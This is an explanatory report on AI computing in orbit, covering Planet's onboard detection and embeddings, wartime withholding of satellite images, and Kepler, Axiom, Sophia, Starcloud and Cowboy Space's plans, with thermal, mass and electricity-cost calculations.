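A Dove pixel covers about 14 square meters, more than a car does, and records only one average brightness in each color band. Many arrangements of cars, shadows and asphalt would give the same average, so the model generates a likely one based on its training images. The sharper picture could help a farmer see the edge of a field, but it could also show a car that was never there. Planet describes this as "extracting new levels of detail from legacy data", which makes it sound as if the camera recorded the added detail. Anyone using these images as evidence would also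 need the originals.

The searchable index relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize what each patch of an image looks like. Patches that look alike have similar lists, so a computer can find deforestation or new airstrips by comparing numbers instead of examining every picture again. Planet Labs already has an AI app in open beta, which it demonstrates by asking for places in Brazil where rainforest has been cleared. At the Doves' resolution, one full picture of Earth's land contains about 11 trillion pixels, so calculating embeddings every day takes a lot of computing.

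Nvidia's GeoNeMo, an open toolkit announced on 1 December 2026, is meant to speed this up. *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) lists its main parts, including cuGeo and cuRF, libraries for processing geographic and radar data on GPUs, and tools for AI agents and for adapting general models to satellite images. According to Nvidia's technical post of the same day, Planet is adopting GeoNeMo to prepare images and calculate embeddings for its AI app. Casterline, who also worked on the technical post, wrote only that Planet and several other organizations were "exploring" workflows built with GeoNeMo. Neither post gives a measured gain for Planet, so Planet may still be testing the toolkit.

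### What an onboard model can miss

A model trained to find airplanes will detect only airplanes. Pelican-4 would not have sent a warning if the Alice Springs picture had shown a fuel depot on fire beside the runway. Planet can add other models fairly easily because it runs its onboard programs in Docker containers, sealed packages that engineers can replace without disturbing other software. But somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. If the full image arrives a few hours later, people on the ground can still find what the model missed.

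If the satellite never sends the image, that safeguard disappears and the archive has a gap. Castro Traba and colleagues suggest that a satellite could skip the download when its software finds that a scene hasn't changed. The Next Web similarly describes a Pelican photographing a port and sending only what is new.

Reporters relied on that archive during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how the Washington Post checked whether satellite images released by Iran were genuine by comparing them with older pictures from Planet. The reporters found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Ten of the damaged structures were visible in Planet's pictures but missing from Iran's. The reporters could not have made this comparison with only a list of airplanes or ships that a satellite had detected.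 Planet has not announced plans to stop sending full images, and its work on embeddings depends on having them.

### Military customers and withheld images

Defense and intelligence, the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, grew by more than 50% in a year, according to CJR. The company's contracts include a €240 million deal with Germany and a $12.8 million deal with an American intelligence agency to monitor ships in the Asia-Pacific region. Faster alerts would help armies find and attack airplanes before they take off, as well as helping fire services.

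Planet restricted its pictures during the war to keep them from being used against American and allied forces. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf region by four days, and on 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet began withholding the images indefinitely on 4 April at the US government's request. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he wasn't sure an indefinite one did. He suspected that the government was more concerned about embarrassing pictures.

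In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the Trump administration was again pressing satellite companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones. By 2 December, companies were again limiting images of the region, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

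Onboard processing could make this unequal access worse. A government customer might receive an alert within minutes, while journalists wait weeks for the image or never get it. Without the image, they couldn't check whether the model had mistaken a civilian airplane for a military one. Planet hasn't said in its announcements about onboard AI whether restrictions on images would also apply to alerts.

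## Kepler, Axiom and Sophia: shared computers in orbit

Planet runs its own models on its own satellites, but three of Nvidia's other partners want to do the computing for other operators' satellites, much as a cloud company rents out servers on the ground. Kepler Communications has ten satellites in orbit with Jetson Orin computers. Axiom Space and Sophia Space are developing similar services, and both have started on Kepler's satellites instead of launching their own.

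### Kepler's relay network

Kepler, a Toronto company founded in 2015, mainly moves data. When a customer's satellite is out of range of a ground antenna, it can send its data by laser to a nearby Kepler satellite. The data then passes from one Kepler satellite to the next until it reaches one in range of an antenna (Deutscher, *Satellite developer Kepler raises $430M in funding*, 2026).

Kepler launched the ten satellites of this network on 11 January 2026. Each weighs about 300 kg and has several GPUs and terabytes of storage, according to Converge Digest. The laser terminals follow a standard set by the Space Development Agency, part of the US military, so satellites from different manufacturers can connect to them. Kepler has launched 33 satellites in all, but only these ten make up its computing network. (Deutscher counts 12 relay satellites, which doesn't match Kepler's own figure.)

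SatNews (2026) reported that each satellite carries four of the 40 Jetson Orin modules. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Deploys First Space-Based, Scalable Cloud Infrastructure Powered by NVIDIA* (2026) doesn't specify which Orin model they are. The whole network would have a peak speed of 1,600 trillion operations per second with the slowest model, the Orin Nano, or 11,000 trillion with the AGX Orin. That is equivalent to between 0.4 and 2.8 H100 GPUs, while an ordinary AI server on the ground often has eight.

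Çelebi (2026) called the network the largest compute cluster in orbit, which is fair if "largest" refers to the number of connected processors. But the single H100 on Starcloud-1 would be faster than all ten satellites combined if they carried Orin Nanos, and about as fast if they carried the Orin NX.

The processors also can't work together as closely as those in a data center. A laser link carries 2.5 gigabits per second, or about 0.3 gigabytes, while an AGX Orin reads its own memory about 650 times as fast. Splitting one large language model among several satellites would therefore leave the processors waiting for data most of the time. The satellites are much better suited to sharing a batch of images, because each can analyze its portion independently.

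Kepler can move a job to another satellite if the first becomes unavailable. This protects customers from crashes and broken hardware, but not from the silent errors that radiation can cause. A customer could catch those errors by running the same job on three of a satellite's four Jetsons.

### What the AI does for the network, and for whom

Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, said in Nvidia's March press release that Jetson Orin lets Kepler "intelligently manage and route data" across its satellites. Kepler's own announcement mentions "autonomous network operations" and "intelligent data optimization" but doesn't explain either.

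Finding a path through the network shouldn't need AI. The satellites move in predictable orbits, so ordinary software can work out hours ahead which ones will be in view of each other. A trained model could be more useful for less predictable problems, such as a surge in demand or a laser terminal that is starting to fail. It could also rank images by content, so that a picture of a fire is sent before a picture of clouds. Kepler hasn't described what it has built, so it is unclear how much of this the network already does.

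Kepler had 18 customers in April, according to Çelebi, but not all of them were necessarily running software in orbit. Some pay Kepler to relay data or carry their instruments. *Kepler raises $615 million to build defence sensing network in orbit* (Ladurantaye, 2026) names OroraTech, which detects wildfires, and NorthStar and Vyoma, which track objects in space, along with contracts from the European and Canadian space agencies. Vyoma's latest deal is for sensors on ten satellites that Kepler hasn't launched yet.

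Kepler described its network as "commercially operational" in March but didn't launch its commercial relay service until August (Jamison, *Kepler Launches Commercial Optical Data Relay Service*, 2026). By then it was also providing computing to commercial and government partners, according to Nichols's *Kepler Communications’ space-based data centres come online* (2026). The two companies publicly linked to software on the satellites, Axiom and Sophia, both hope to sell computing in orbit themselves. Their tests show that the service works to some extent but are weak evidence of demand from people who just want an image analyzed.

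On 30 November, Kepler announced that it had raised $430 million (615 million Canadian dollars) from investors willing to bet on that demand. It plans to launch its next group of satellites in 2028, with laser links of up to 100 gigabits per second and room for customers' own hardware. Part of the group will fly on Rocket Lab's Neutron rocket, according to *Kepler Series D raises $615 million, may be Canada's first space unicorn* (Boucher, 2026). Mitry told Ladurantaye that the group would have about 30 satellites, with more launches in 2029 and 2030. Deutscher gives a much slower long-term pace of ten satellites every two years. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and Mitry's is probably the better guide to the current plan.

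Much of the money will go toward detecting missiles and other fast threats for governments. This is a more convincing use for computers in orbit than Deutscher's example of an investment firm wanting crop yields, because the firm could usually wait a few hours. A weapon flying at Mach 15 covers more than 250 km in a minute, so a warning that waits for the next ground station may arrive too late. But the existing satellites weren't launched for missile warning, and Kepler still has to add the sensors.

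### Axiom's nodes on Kepler's satellites

Axiom Space, an American company building a commercial space station, has been testing computers in orbit for longer than the other two. In 2022 it took a Snowcone, a small Amazon cloud computer, to the International Space Station and ran an AI model on it. A second computer, AxDCU-1, went up in August 2025 with software from Red Hat. Axiom's product page lists AI, data fusion and cybersecurity among the applications AxDCU-1 can run, but gives no results.

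In April 2025, Axiom Space (2025) announced that it would launch its first two "orbital data center nodes" by the end of that year. They reached orbit on 11 January 2026 as part of Kepler's launch. The nodes are computers aboard Kepler's satellites rather than satellites themselves. Aviation Week called them "free-flying", which distinguishes them from computers on a space station.

Nvidia listed Axiom among the users of its hardware without naming a product. Axiom's two nodes may well contain Jetson Orins. Kepler Communications' *Kepler Announces On-Orbit Compute Capacity on Optical Data Relay Network* offers customers the option to buy or lease the computers on its satellites, and also presents an agreement with Axiom. If Axiom took up that offer, its nodes could be among the computers Kepler counts in its total of 40 Jetsons, so adding them to that total could count the same hardware twice.

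Axiom's page also gives the speed of the laser links as 2.5 gigabytes per second, which is eight times too high. Introl's *First Orbital Data Center Nodes Reach Space* gives 2.5 gigabits per second. The lower figure makes more sense because Axiom Space had earlier planned for links of up to 10 gigabits per second, and 2.5 gigabytes is 20 gigabits.

Neely (2026) reports in *The orbital computing business is sending less data home (Tech Economics)* that by October 2026 the two nodes were operating and had received an encrypted workload in preparation for a demonstration. Neely was summarizing another article and didn't say what the software did. Moving a program onto a node is a useful first step, but it shows little about how well the node would serve a paying customer.

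Axiom Space and Spacebilt also plan a larger node on the International Space Station, with a Skyloom laser terminal so that both the crew and passing satellites can use it. Since 2023, Axiom has planned to put a data center inside its own station as well. It hopes to grow from kilowatts to megawatts of computing from 2030 onward. The four AGX Orins on a Kepler satellite use at most 240 watts, so one megawatt would be more than 4,000 times as much power.

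Axiom advertises its data centers as operating "beyond national jurisdictions". This is legally wrong, because under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. Canadian law is likely to matter for data stored on a Canadian company's satellite, as are the laws of the countries where the data reaches the ground. Mitry, by contrast, promotes the same satellites by presenting Kepler's Canadian ownership as a reason to trust it.

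### Sophia's flat computers

Sophia Space, based in Pasadena, California, has designed a computer called TILE that generates its own power and radiates its own heat. Each TILE is one meter square, according to a copy of the company's website titled *Orbital compute and data centers*. One side has solar cells. Entrepreneur Loop's *Sophia Space Raises $10M Seed to Build Orbital Data Centers* describes four Jetson Orins inside and a heat spreader that presses against an aluminum radiator. The design has no pumps or coolant loops.

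Operators could add TILEs to their own spacecraft or rent time on Sophia's satellites. The company wants to eventually join many TILEs into one large surface. Its founder, Leon Alkalai, said in a statement published by the law firm Knobbe Martens that this surface would always have sunlight for power and radiate into deep space. GeekWire reported that Sophia plans to use dawn-dusk orbits so that one face can stay toward the Sun and the other away from it.

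A square meter of surface can easily radiate the heat from four small computers. If the TILE uses AGX Orins at full power, the four produce 240 watts. Adding the 150 W/m² that Turyshev allows for absorbed heat brings the total to 390 watts. A square meter with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates that much at an average temperature of about 23 °C.

The heat first has to spread out from four small spots. Each Jetson heats its own quarter of the TILE, and aluminum gets cooler with distance from the chip because it resists the flow of heat. If each quarter is treated as a disc that loses heat evenly across its surface, the drop in temperature from the chip's mounting to the outer edge is

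$$\Delta T = \frac{P}{2\pi k t}\left[\ln\frac{R}{r} - \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)\right].$$

Here $P$ is the heat from one Jetson, 60 watts, $k$ is the thermal conductivity of a common aluminum alloy, about 170 watts per meter per kelvin, and $t$ is the plate's thickness. The heat enters over a patch of radius $r$, assumed to be 5 cm, and $R$ is 28 cm, the radius of a disc with the same area as a quarter of the TILE.

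A plate 3 mm thick weighs 8 kg, and the drop is about 23 degrees. Even if all of that were added to the average temperature, the mounting would be at 46 °C, well below the 80 °C limit that Sewtz and Lampariello used for a Jetson. A plate 1 mm thick would save more than 5 kg, but the drop would rise to 70 degrees, which is too much, so Sophia needs a separate heat spreader. A layer of graphite or a flat vapor chamber can carry heat sideways much better than aluminum of the same weight.

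Passive cooling therefore looks sound for Jetson Orin. More powerful chips would be harder to fit, and electricity would run short before cooling became impossible. The solar cells that Gaalema and colleagues assume would supply about 360 watts per square meter. Sophia also offers Blackwell chips, according to the copy of its website, but four Jetson Thor modules, which belong to that generation, can draw 520 watts, more than a square meter of those cells would supply. A single Rubin GPU would need the sunlight from about five TILEs, and its heat would enter the plate through a very small area.

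Sophia has software in orbit, but no TILE has flown yet. Under an agreement announced on 13 April 2026, Sophia was to start deploying "edge compute nodes" on Kepler's satellites late that year, according to ISS Tracker's *Sophia and Kepler to marry orbital compute with optical links*. Kepler's next satellites don't launch until 2028, so any test on its network in 2026 had to use the Jetsons already in orbit rather than new computers from Sophia.

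On 18 November, Sophia Space (2026) announced that it had installed its operating system, SOOS, on several Kepler satellites. The software is meant to coordinate computing across spacecraft. EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) notes that Sophia released no performance figures and didn't identify the satellites. It also cites a report by Payload that SOOS ran on several processors aboard each of two satellites and moved between them over a laser link. Sophia hasn't confirmed that report, but if it is right, the company has already tested the most important part of its software.

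The first TILE is due to fly in 2027 on a satellite built by Apex, another California company, according to Via Satellite's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo* (2026). In September 2026, Sophia Space (2026) announced a partnership with the aerospace company Redwire. Sophia hopes to have working orbital data centers in the 2030s.

Sophia has far less money than Kepler. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech* put its total funding at $13.5 million after its first large round. In June 2026 Sophia was completing another round of $7 million, in which investors would receive their shares later. One investor was EverGreen, a network of former Nvidia employees, not Nvidia itself. w.media's *Sophia Space banks US$ 7 million as space compute race heats up* (2026) gives a new total of $22 million, slightly more than the sum of those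 two figures. That should pay for a demonstration, but a fleet of data centers would cost much more.

### One job, from upload to answer

Suppose a company has an imaging satellite with a laser terminal but no AI computer, and wants to find ships in its pictures. The company first packages its detection model with the software it needs to run, then uploads the package to Kepler's satellites. It has to repeat this only when it changes the model.

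The satellite then takes a 512 MB picture, the same size as the one in the Pelican example, and sends it to a Kepler satellite. The four Jetsons there search it and produce a 9 KB list of ships and their positions. Kepler's satellites pass the list along until one can send it to the ground.

These are estimates of the time each step would take, not measurements:

| Step | Amount | Speed | Time |
|---|---:|---|---:|
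| Upload the software, once | 500 MB | 10 megabits per second (assumed) | 7 minutes |
| Send the picture by laser | 512 MB | 2.5 gigabits per second | 1.6 seconds |
| Find the ships | 10 trillion operations | Four Jetson Orins at a tenth of peak speed | 0.1–0.6 seconds |
| Relay the list through five laser links | 9 kB | Mostly limited by the speed of light | 0.07 seconds |

The range for finding the ships depends on whether the satellites carry AGX Orins or Orin Nanos. The last row assumes the ten satellites are evenly spaced around one orbit at about 600 km, which would put neighbors 4,300 km apart. Light covers that distance in 14 milliseconds.

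The whole job could take about two seconds, but the company might wait much longer for it to start. The laser beams are narrow, so the two satellites have to point at each other very accurately before they can exchange data. Customers book these connections in advance. A Kepler satellite also has to be in view, and ten satellites can't cover every orbit all the time. Kepler expects the 2028 group to extend coverage to 95% of low Earth orbit.

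The company also has to trust Kepler with its pictures. Encryption protects them in transit, but an ordinary detection model can work only on decrypted data, so each picture is briefly readable on a computer that other customers use. Kepler promises to keep customers' workloads isolated. A defense ministry would want to test that promise, or would pay for its own computer.

A fast relay also weakens the case for processing the picture in orbit. If the satellite can send 512 MB to Kepler in 1.6 seconds, Kepler could pass the whole picture to the ground, where a much more powerful computer could find the ships. One laser link running all day could carry 27 terabytes, nearly as much as Planet's entire Dove fleet sent down each day in 2022. Neely similarly objects that cheaper bandwidth could keep computing in orbit a niche business.

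Kepler's computers are more useful when many customers compete for the same connection to the ground, because a satellite can send tens of thousands of lists of ships in the time one picture takes. They can also combine data from several satellites, or send an answer straight to another spacecraft that needs to act on it. With only ten satellites and a few customers, the network may not be crowded enough yet for the saved capacity to matter much. Links of 100 gigabits per second would make full pictures easier to send, so Kepler's 2028 satellites will need far more traffic or more urgent work to keep their processors busy.

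## Starcloud and Aetherflux: data-center chips in orbit

The four Jetsons on a Kepler satellite together draw at most 240 watts, about a third of what one H100 can use. Starcloud and Aetherflux, two of Nvidia's six partners, want to fly data-center chips like the H100, a few at a time at first and eventually millions. Starcloud has already run an H100 in orbit. Aetherflux, which renamed itself Cowboy Space in May 2026, has launched one satellite to test a laser.

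### What Starcloud-1 did

Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, launched Starcloud-1 in November 2025 on a SpaceX rocket shared with other customers. The satellite weighs 60 kg and has about 1 kilowatt of power, according to TBPN Digest's *Star Cloud founder defends space based GPU compute* (2025), a summary of an interview with chief executive Philip Johnston. Payload reported that the rocket was bound for a mid-inclination orbit. Starcloud-1 therefore couldn't test how it would operate in the nearly continuous sunlight of a dawn-dusk orbit.

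Starcloud has published little about how it cooled the GPU. According to Nvidia's profile of the company, a silver module holds the H100, and Starcloud's data centers radiate their heat as infrared. Cooling a satellite this small isn't very hard. With Turyshev's allowances, a kilowatt of heat needs about 2 m² of emitting surface at 77 °C, and a box measuring 60 by 60 by 90 cm has nearly 3 m² of outer surface. Larger satellites lose this advantage because their volume for computers grows faster than their surface area. Starcloud-1 was therefore a fair test of whether an H100 can work in a vacuum, but not of the large unfolding radiators that Starcloud's later designs need.

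In December 2025, Starcloud used the H100 to train a small language model and run a larger one. Starcloud calls the larger model "a version of Gemini", but Parameter's *Nvidia Chip Powers Breakthrough Space AI Training Mission* identifies it as Gemma, a family of open models that Google builds with some of the same research as Gemini. The smaller Gemma models would also fit on a Jetson.

Starcloud trained a model on the works of Shakespeare using NanoGPT, a compact program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy's standard Shakespeare example trains a model with about 10 million weights in around three minutes on an A100. If Starcloud ran something similar, it showed that the hardware and software worked together, but the run was too short to reveal much about the effects of radiation. Google's tests suggest that one of its chips would produce an unnoticed wrong result about every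 41 days in a dawn-dusk orbit. At that rate, a three-minute run has about a one in 20,000 chance of such an error.

In an interview at an event, published in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, Johnston also claimed other firsts. One was high-powered inference on data from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a sharp image by combining many echoes recorded as the satellite moves. This is a good use for a large GPU in orbit because the raw echo data is so large. Another claim, that Starcloud was "the first to train a model in space", is too broad. In 2023, researchers at the University of Oxford reported training a small cloud-detection model aboard a satellite. On its own page, Starcloud claims more narrowly to be the first to train a large language model.

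Starcloud also says the H100 is 100 times more powerful than any GPU flown before it. That figure looks too high. Aethero's satellite carried a Jetson Orin NX into orbit in August 2024, and the H100's peak speed is about 40 times the Orin NX's by Nvidia's figures for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity.

Starcloud's page lists its firsts but omits how many hours the GPU ran, how hot it became, how many errors it made and whether any part of the computer failed. Johnston said the company had "an enormous amount of telemetry" on how the GPU behaves in space. Publishing some of it would help other engineers more than another first would, because they could compare data from an H100 in orbit with Google's particle-beam results.

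The flight influenced Starcloud's later designs. TNW's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* reports three lessons: how hot the chips can run determines the size of the radiators, the position of the shielding matters, and hardware that would normally sit still in a data center has to survive the hard shaking of a launch. Johnston also said that Nvidia invested because of the flight data and examined the technology more thoroughly than any venture investor had. This is some evidence that the results were good, but Nvidia also gains from a customer that wants to put its GPUs in orbit.

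### Starcloud-2 and the plan for 88,000 satellites

Starcloud-2 is meant to be the company's first commercial satellite. According to Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite*, it will carry several GPUs, including a Blackwell chip, along with an Amazon server and a bitcoin miner. It will also have the largest unfolding radiator yet flown on a private satellite. Starcloud planned to launch it in October 2026 but missed that date.

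The Amazon server comes from Outposts, a product that lets customers run Amazon's cloud software on equipment in their own buildings. A customer already using that software could move a program to the satellite with fewer changes. Johnston announced the plan in a LinkedIn post quoted in *Starcloud prepares to launch AWS Outpost into space* (2026).

Bitcoin mining suits an early orbital computer quite well. A miner makes huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle and sends down only the rare correct ones. It needs almost no data from the ground and can stop in Earth's shadow without losing any work. Radiation errors also do little harm, because a spoiled guess is just one more wrong guess and anybody can check a solution almost instantly. These advantages don't make mining profitable in orbit, where revenue must also cover the cost of launching the chip.

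The radiator is the most important part of the test. According to Summify's notes on the company, Starcloud-2 would be at least ten times as powerful as Starcloud-1. If its electricity supply also grew tenfold, to 10 kilowatts, the satellite would need 20 to 25 m² of emitting surface under Turyshev's assumptions. Panels of that size have to fold up for launch, open without leaking and spread heat evenly for years.

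Starcloud-3, the design after that, would have 200 kilowatts of power and weigh three tonnes, or 15 kg per kilowatt. That is less than half the 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of Turyshev's design. SpaceX's Starship would release these satellites one after another through a slot.

Johnston said that Starcloud's second-generation radiator has a tenth of the mass per watt of the one on the International Space Station. The station sheds about 70 kilowatts through six radiators weighing roughly 1.1 tonnes each, or about 96 kg per kilowatt. A tenth of that is about 10 kg per kilowatt, which is better than the 12.5 kg in Turyshev's example and within his realistic range. But at 200 kilowatts, radiators this light would still weigh 1.9 tonnes, leaving 1.1 tonnes of Starcloud-3's mass for the computers, the frame, the steering and roughly 1,000 m² of solar panels. The panels would have to weigh well under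 1 kg per square meter, against 6 kg for the space station array that Gaalema and colleagues list. Starcloud-3 therefore needs a further large cut in radiator mass, solar panels much lighter than that array, or both.

Starcloud asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to 88,000 of them. SiliconANGLE's *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (2026) gives their combined capacity as 20 gigawatts, or about 227 kilowatts each, so the plan evidently depends on a satellite like Starcloud-3. In its FCC form, *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026), Starcloud estimated that each satellite would operate for five years. Starcloud would then have to replace 17,600 a year to keep 88,000 in service. At three tonnes per satellite and 100 tonnes per launch, the replacements alone would take about 530 Starship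 flights a year.

Starcloud has raised about $454 million. Sacra puts its funding before 2026 at about $34 million. The company raised $170 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion, then $250 million in August at $2.3 billion, in a round that Nvidia and Cisco joined. It is building a factory for its Starcloud-3 satellites in Woodinville, Washington, but the satellites need a rocket controlled by SpaceX, which plans orbital data centers of its own.

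Starcloud has also arranged to send a prototype data center to lunar orbit on a Firefly Aerospace vehicle in 2028, Boyle (2026) reported in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*. The case for a computer in lunar orbit is stronger than the case for an orbiting computer that serves customers on Earth, because the link from the Moon to Earth is much longer and more crowded.

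### The five-gigawatt station and its cheap electricity

Starcloud first became known for a much larger idea, a 5-gigawatt data center with solar panels and radiators covering a square 4 km on each side. It presented the design in *Why We Should Train AI in Space*, a white paper from September 2024, when the company was called Lumen Orbit. Rockets would deliver the station as 125 modules of 40 megawatts each. Each module would weigh around 100 tonnes and fit in one Starship.

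The white paper compares ten years of running such a module in orbit and on the ground. On the ground it would use 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $140 million at 4 cents each. In orbit, Starcloud counts $2 million for the solar array and $5 million for the launch, so the electricity works out at

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000 + \$5{,}000{,}000}{40{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 87{,}600\ \text{h}} \approx \$0.002\ \text{per kWh}.$$

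That is a twentieth of the price on the ground. Cooling and backup generators raise the ground total to $167 million, while radiation shielding raises the orbital total to $8.2 million. Starcloud leaves out the cost of the computers, which it treats as about the same in both places.

The arithmetic is correct, so the claim depends on its inputs. The radiator assumptions are among the more reasonable ones. Starcloud assumes a black panel at 20 °C that emits from both sides, which gives 838 watts per square meter, or 633 after subtracting absorbed heat. With an emissivity of 0.9 and Turyshev's figure of 150 watts absorbed per square meter on each face, the same panel would shed about 450 watts per square meter, so the radiators would need to be 40% larger. That correction is significant but not fatal. A 20 °C radiator also leaves plenty of room for the temperature drops between chip and panel.

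Mass is a much bigger problem. A 40-megawatt module weighing 100 tonnes has only 2.5 kg per kilowatt, including solar panels, radiators, structure and computers. The next table gives the masses of other designs scaled to 40 megawatts.

| Design | Mass per kW | Mass at 40 MW | Starship loads of 100 t |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starcloud's 2024 module | 2.5 kg | 100 t | 1 |
| Tethered computers (Bargatin and colleagues) | 5 kg | 200 t | 2 |
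| Combined panels (Gaalema and colleagues) | 9 kg | 360 t | 4 |
| Starcloud-3 | 15 kg | 600 t | 6 |
| Separate radiators (Turyshev) | 34–59 kg | 1,360–2,360 t | 14–24 |

Starcloud's module is half as heavy per kilowatt as the tethered design, which already looks too optimistic. With ordinary hardware, the computers alone would exceed the module's mass budget. A rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs weighs about 1.36 tonnes and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 40 megawatts would require some 330 racks weighing 450 tonnes. Leaving out steel frames and other parts that a satellite doesn't need would reduce the weight, but probably not by a factor of four, and even that would leave no mass for the solar panels and radiators.

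According to TBPN Digest's summary, Johnston tells critics that cooling and radiation are engineering and manufacturing problems, not scientific ones, and that the space station's radiators prove the physics. He is right about the physics, but even with Starcloud's claimed tenfold improvement over the space station, each 40-megawatt module would need nearly 400 tonnes of radiators. Starcloud-3, which the company is preparing to build, is six times as heavy per kilowatt as the 2024 module, so its engineers seem to have moved a long way from that early figure.

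The launch price is equally ambitious. A $5 million launch carrying 100 tonnes costs $50 per kilogram, while Pfandzelter and colleagues use about $2,500 for a shared commercial rocket. Lifetime matters too, since the white paper spreads the costs over ten years but Starcloud told the FCC to expect five. Keeping the $2 million solar array and changing only the other assumptions gives these electricity costs:

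| Mass of a 40 MW module | Launch price per kg | Cost per kWh over 10 years | Cost per kWh over 5 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 t | $50 | 0.2 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 1,360 t | $50 | 2 cents | 4 cents |
| 100 t | $2,500 | 7 cents | 14 cents |
| 1,360 t | $2,500 | 97 cents | 194 cents |

Orbit keeps its cost advantage if only the satellite's life is shorter, but loses it if the satellite also weighs as much as Turyshev's lightest version, even at Starcloud's launch price. At a launch price of $2,500 per kilogram, electricity from orbit costs more than electricity on the ground even with Starcloud's mass. The $2 million price for the solar array is also hard to believe. It comes to 5 cents per watt, less than ordinary ground panels cost, and these panels would also have to be light enough to launch and able to withstand radiation. Independent cost models include many more items, but these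 four are enough to show that the 0.2-cent figure is a goal for a future with very cheap rockets and very light satellites.

Starcloud's comparison leaves out the computers, so it also omits the cost of losing them to early failure. At around $3 million per rack, a commonly reported price, 330 Blackwell racks would cost about $1 billion, seven times the ten-year electricity bill in the comparison. If a tenth of them failed early and nobody could repair them, the loss would be $100 million, more than two-thirds of the electricity bill that orbit is supposed to avoid. Starcloud could reduce the loss by flying spare chips or accepting a gradual decline in output. But GPU reliability still matters nearly as much as the price of energy, which makes the missing results from Starcloud-1 more important.

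### From beaming power to running computers

Baiju Bhatt, who had co-founded the financial app Robinhood, started Aetherflux in 2024 to collect solar power in low orbit and beam it to Earth with infrared lasers, rather than use it there. The company raised $50 million in April 2025 and hoped to sell power to the US Defense Department and for disaster relief, according to Reim's *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo*. These customers could pay far more than the normal price of electricity, because a remote base or a flooded town may otherwise depend on diesel delivered by truck.

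Many older designs for solar power from space used microwaves, which pass through clouds. Infrared light doesn't, but its much shorter wavelength makes a smaller system possible. Every beam spreads as it travels, and the diameter $d$ of the spot on the ground is at best

$$d \approx \frac{2.44\,\lambda L}{D},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $L$ the distance and $D$ the width of the transmitter. An infrared beam with a wavelength of 1 micrometer, sent 500 km through a lens 10 cm wide, makes a spot about 12 m across. Microwaves with a wavelength of 5 cm would need a transmitter 5 km wide to do the same.

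The drawback is that the satellite must turn electricity into light, and the receiver must turn the light back into electricity. If each step keeps half the energy, only a quarter reaches the customer in clear weather, and none in heavy cloud. Using the electricity in orbit, as Google proposes for Suncatcher, avoids these losses.

On 9 December 2025, Aetherflux announced that it would also build orbital data centers, under the name Galactic Brain. The first satellite was due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ISS Tracker's *Space-based solar power startup Aetherflux enters orbital data center race*. Bhatt cited the demand for computing, and in *Startup announces 'Galactic Brain' project to put AI data centers in orbit* he calls the race to build human-level AI "fundamentally a race for compute capacity, and by extension, energy".

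In May 2026, Aetherflux raised $275 million at a $2 billion valuation and renamed itself Cowboy Space. Bhatt said the company would still test power beaming but that its "long-term business focus is on using that power in orbit for AI compute", according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*.

The company's first satellite, Reason-1, launched on 1 October 2026 with a kilowatt-class laser for the beaming test. In late October, Cowboy said its first attempt to send power to a ground receiver was still weeks away.

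### A rocket stage as a data center

Cowboy also plans to build its own rocket, Big Iron. The first stage would land after each flight, while the upper stage would stay in orbit, unfold solar wings and become a one-megawatt data center. Operators normally discard an upper stage or bring it down after it releases its satellite. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026), Cowboy would use the stage's steel walls as a radiator, its ammonia propellant as coolant and its pressurizing nitrogen to open the wings. Joseph Yaffe, the chief operating officer, argued that launching a separate satellite with radiators means "paying for that same metal twice".

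Reusing the metal is a clever way to save mass, but the walls alone can't cool a megawatt of computing. Turyshev calculates that this takes 2,500 m² of radiator at 77 °C. Big Iron is 86 m tall and, Nexithon Technologies says, sized to the width of a road. If it is as wide as two American highway lanes, or 7.3 m, its entire outside surface is just under 2,000 m². The upper stage is only part of that, and some of its surface would face the Sun. Cowboy would need to run the walls much hotter than the chips allow or add a large radiating area, perhaps on the backs of the wings. The unfolded satellite would measure 132 by 73 m, so there should be space.

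Cowboy has given two figures for the number of chips per satellite. In May, it told the FCC that each satellite would weigh 20 to 25 tonnes and carry just under 800 GPUs on Space-1 modules, according to SatNews' *Silicon Valley Space Week Speaker Focus* (2026). In October, it described five racks of Vera Rubin GPUs, or 360 GPUs at 72 per rack. The October figure fits the one-megawatt power supply better. Five racks would need about 1.1 megawatts at Supermicro's figure of 227 kilowatts per rack, while 800 GPUs sharing one megawatt would get at most 1,250 watts each, well below the lower of Rubin's standard power settings.

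Cowboy may have changed its design between May and October. In May, it may have meant to run more GPUs at lower power, which would make them easier to cool. The GPUs may also have been counted differently, since Nvidia once counted a Rubin GPU's two processor dies separately, which would make 720 in five racks. A satellite designer can't yet work out from these numbers how much power and cooling a Space-1 module needs.

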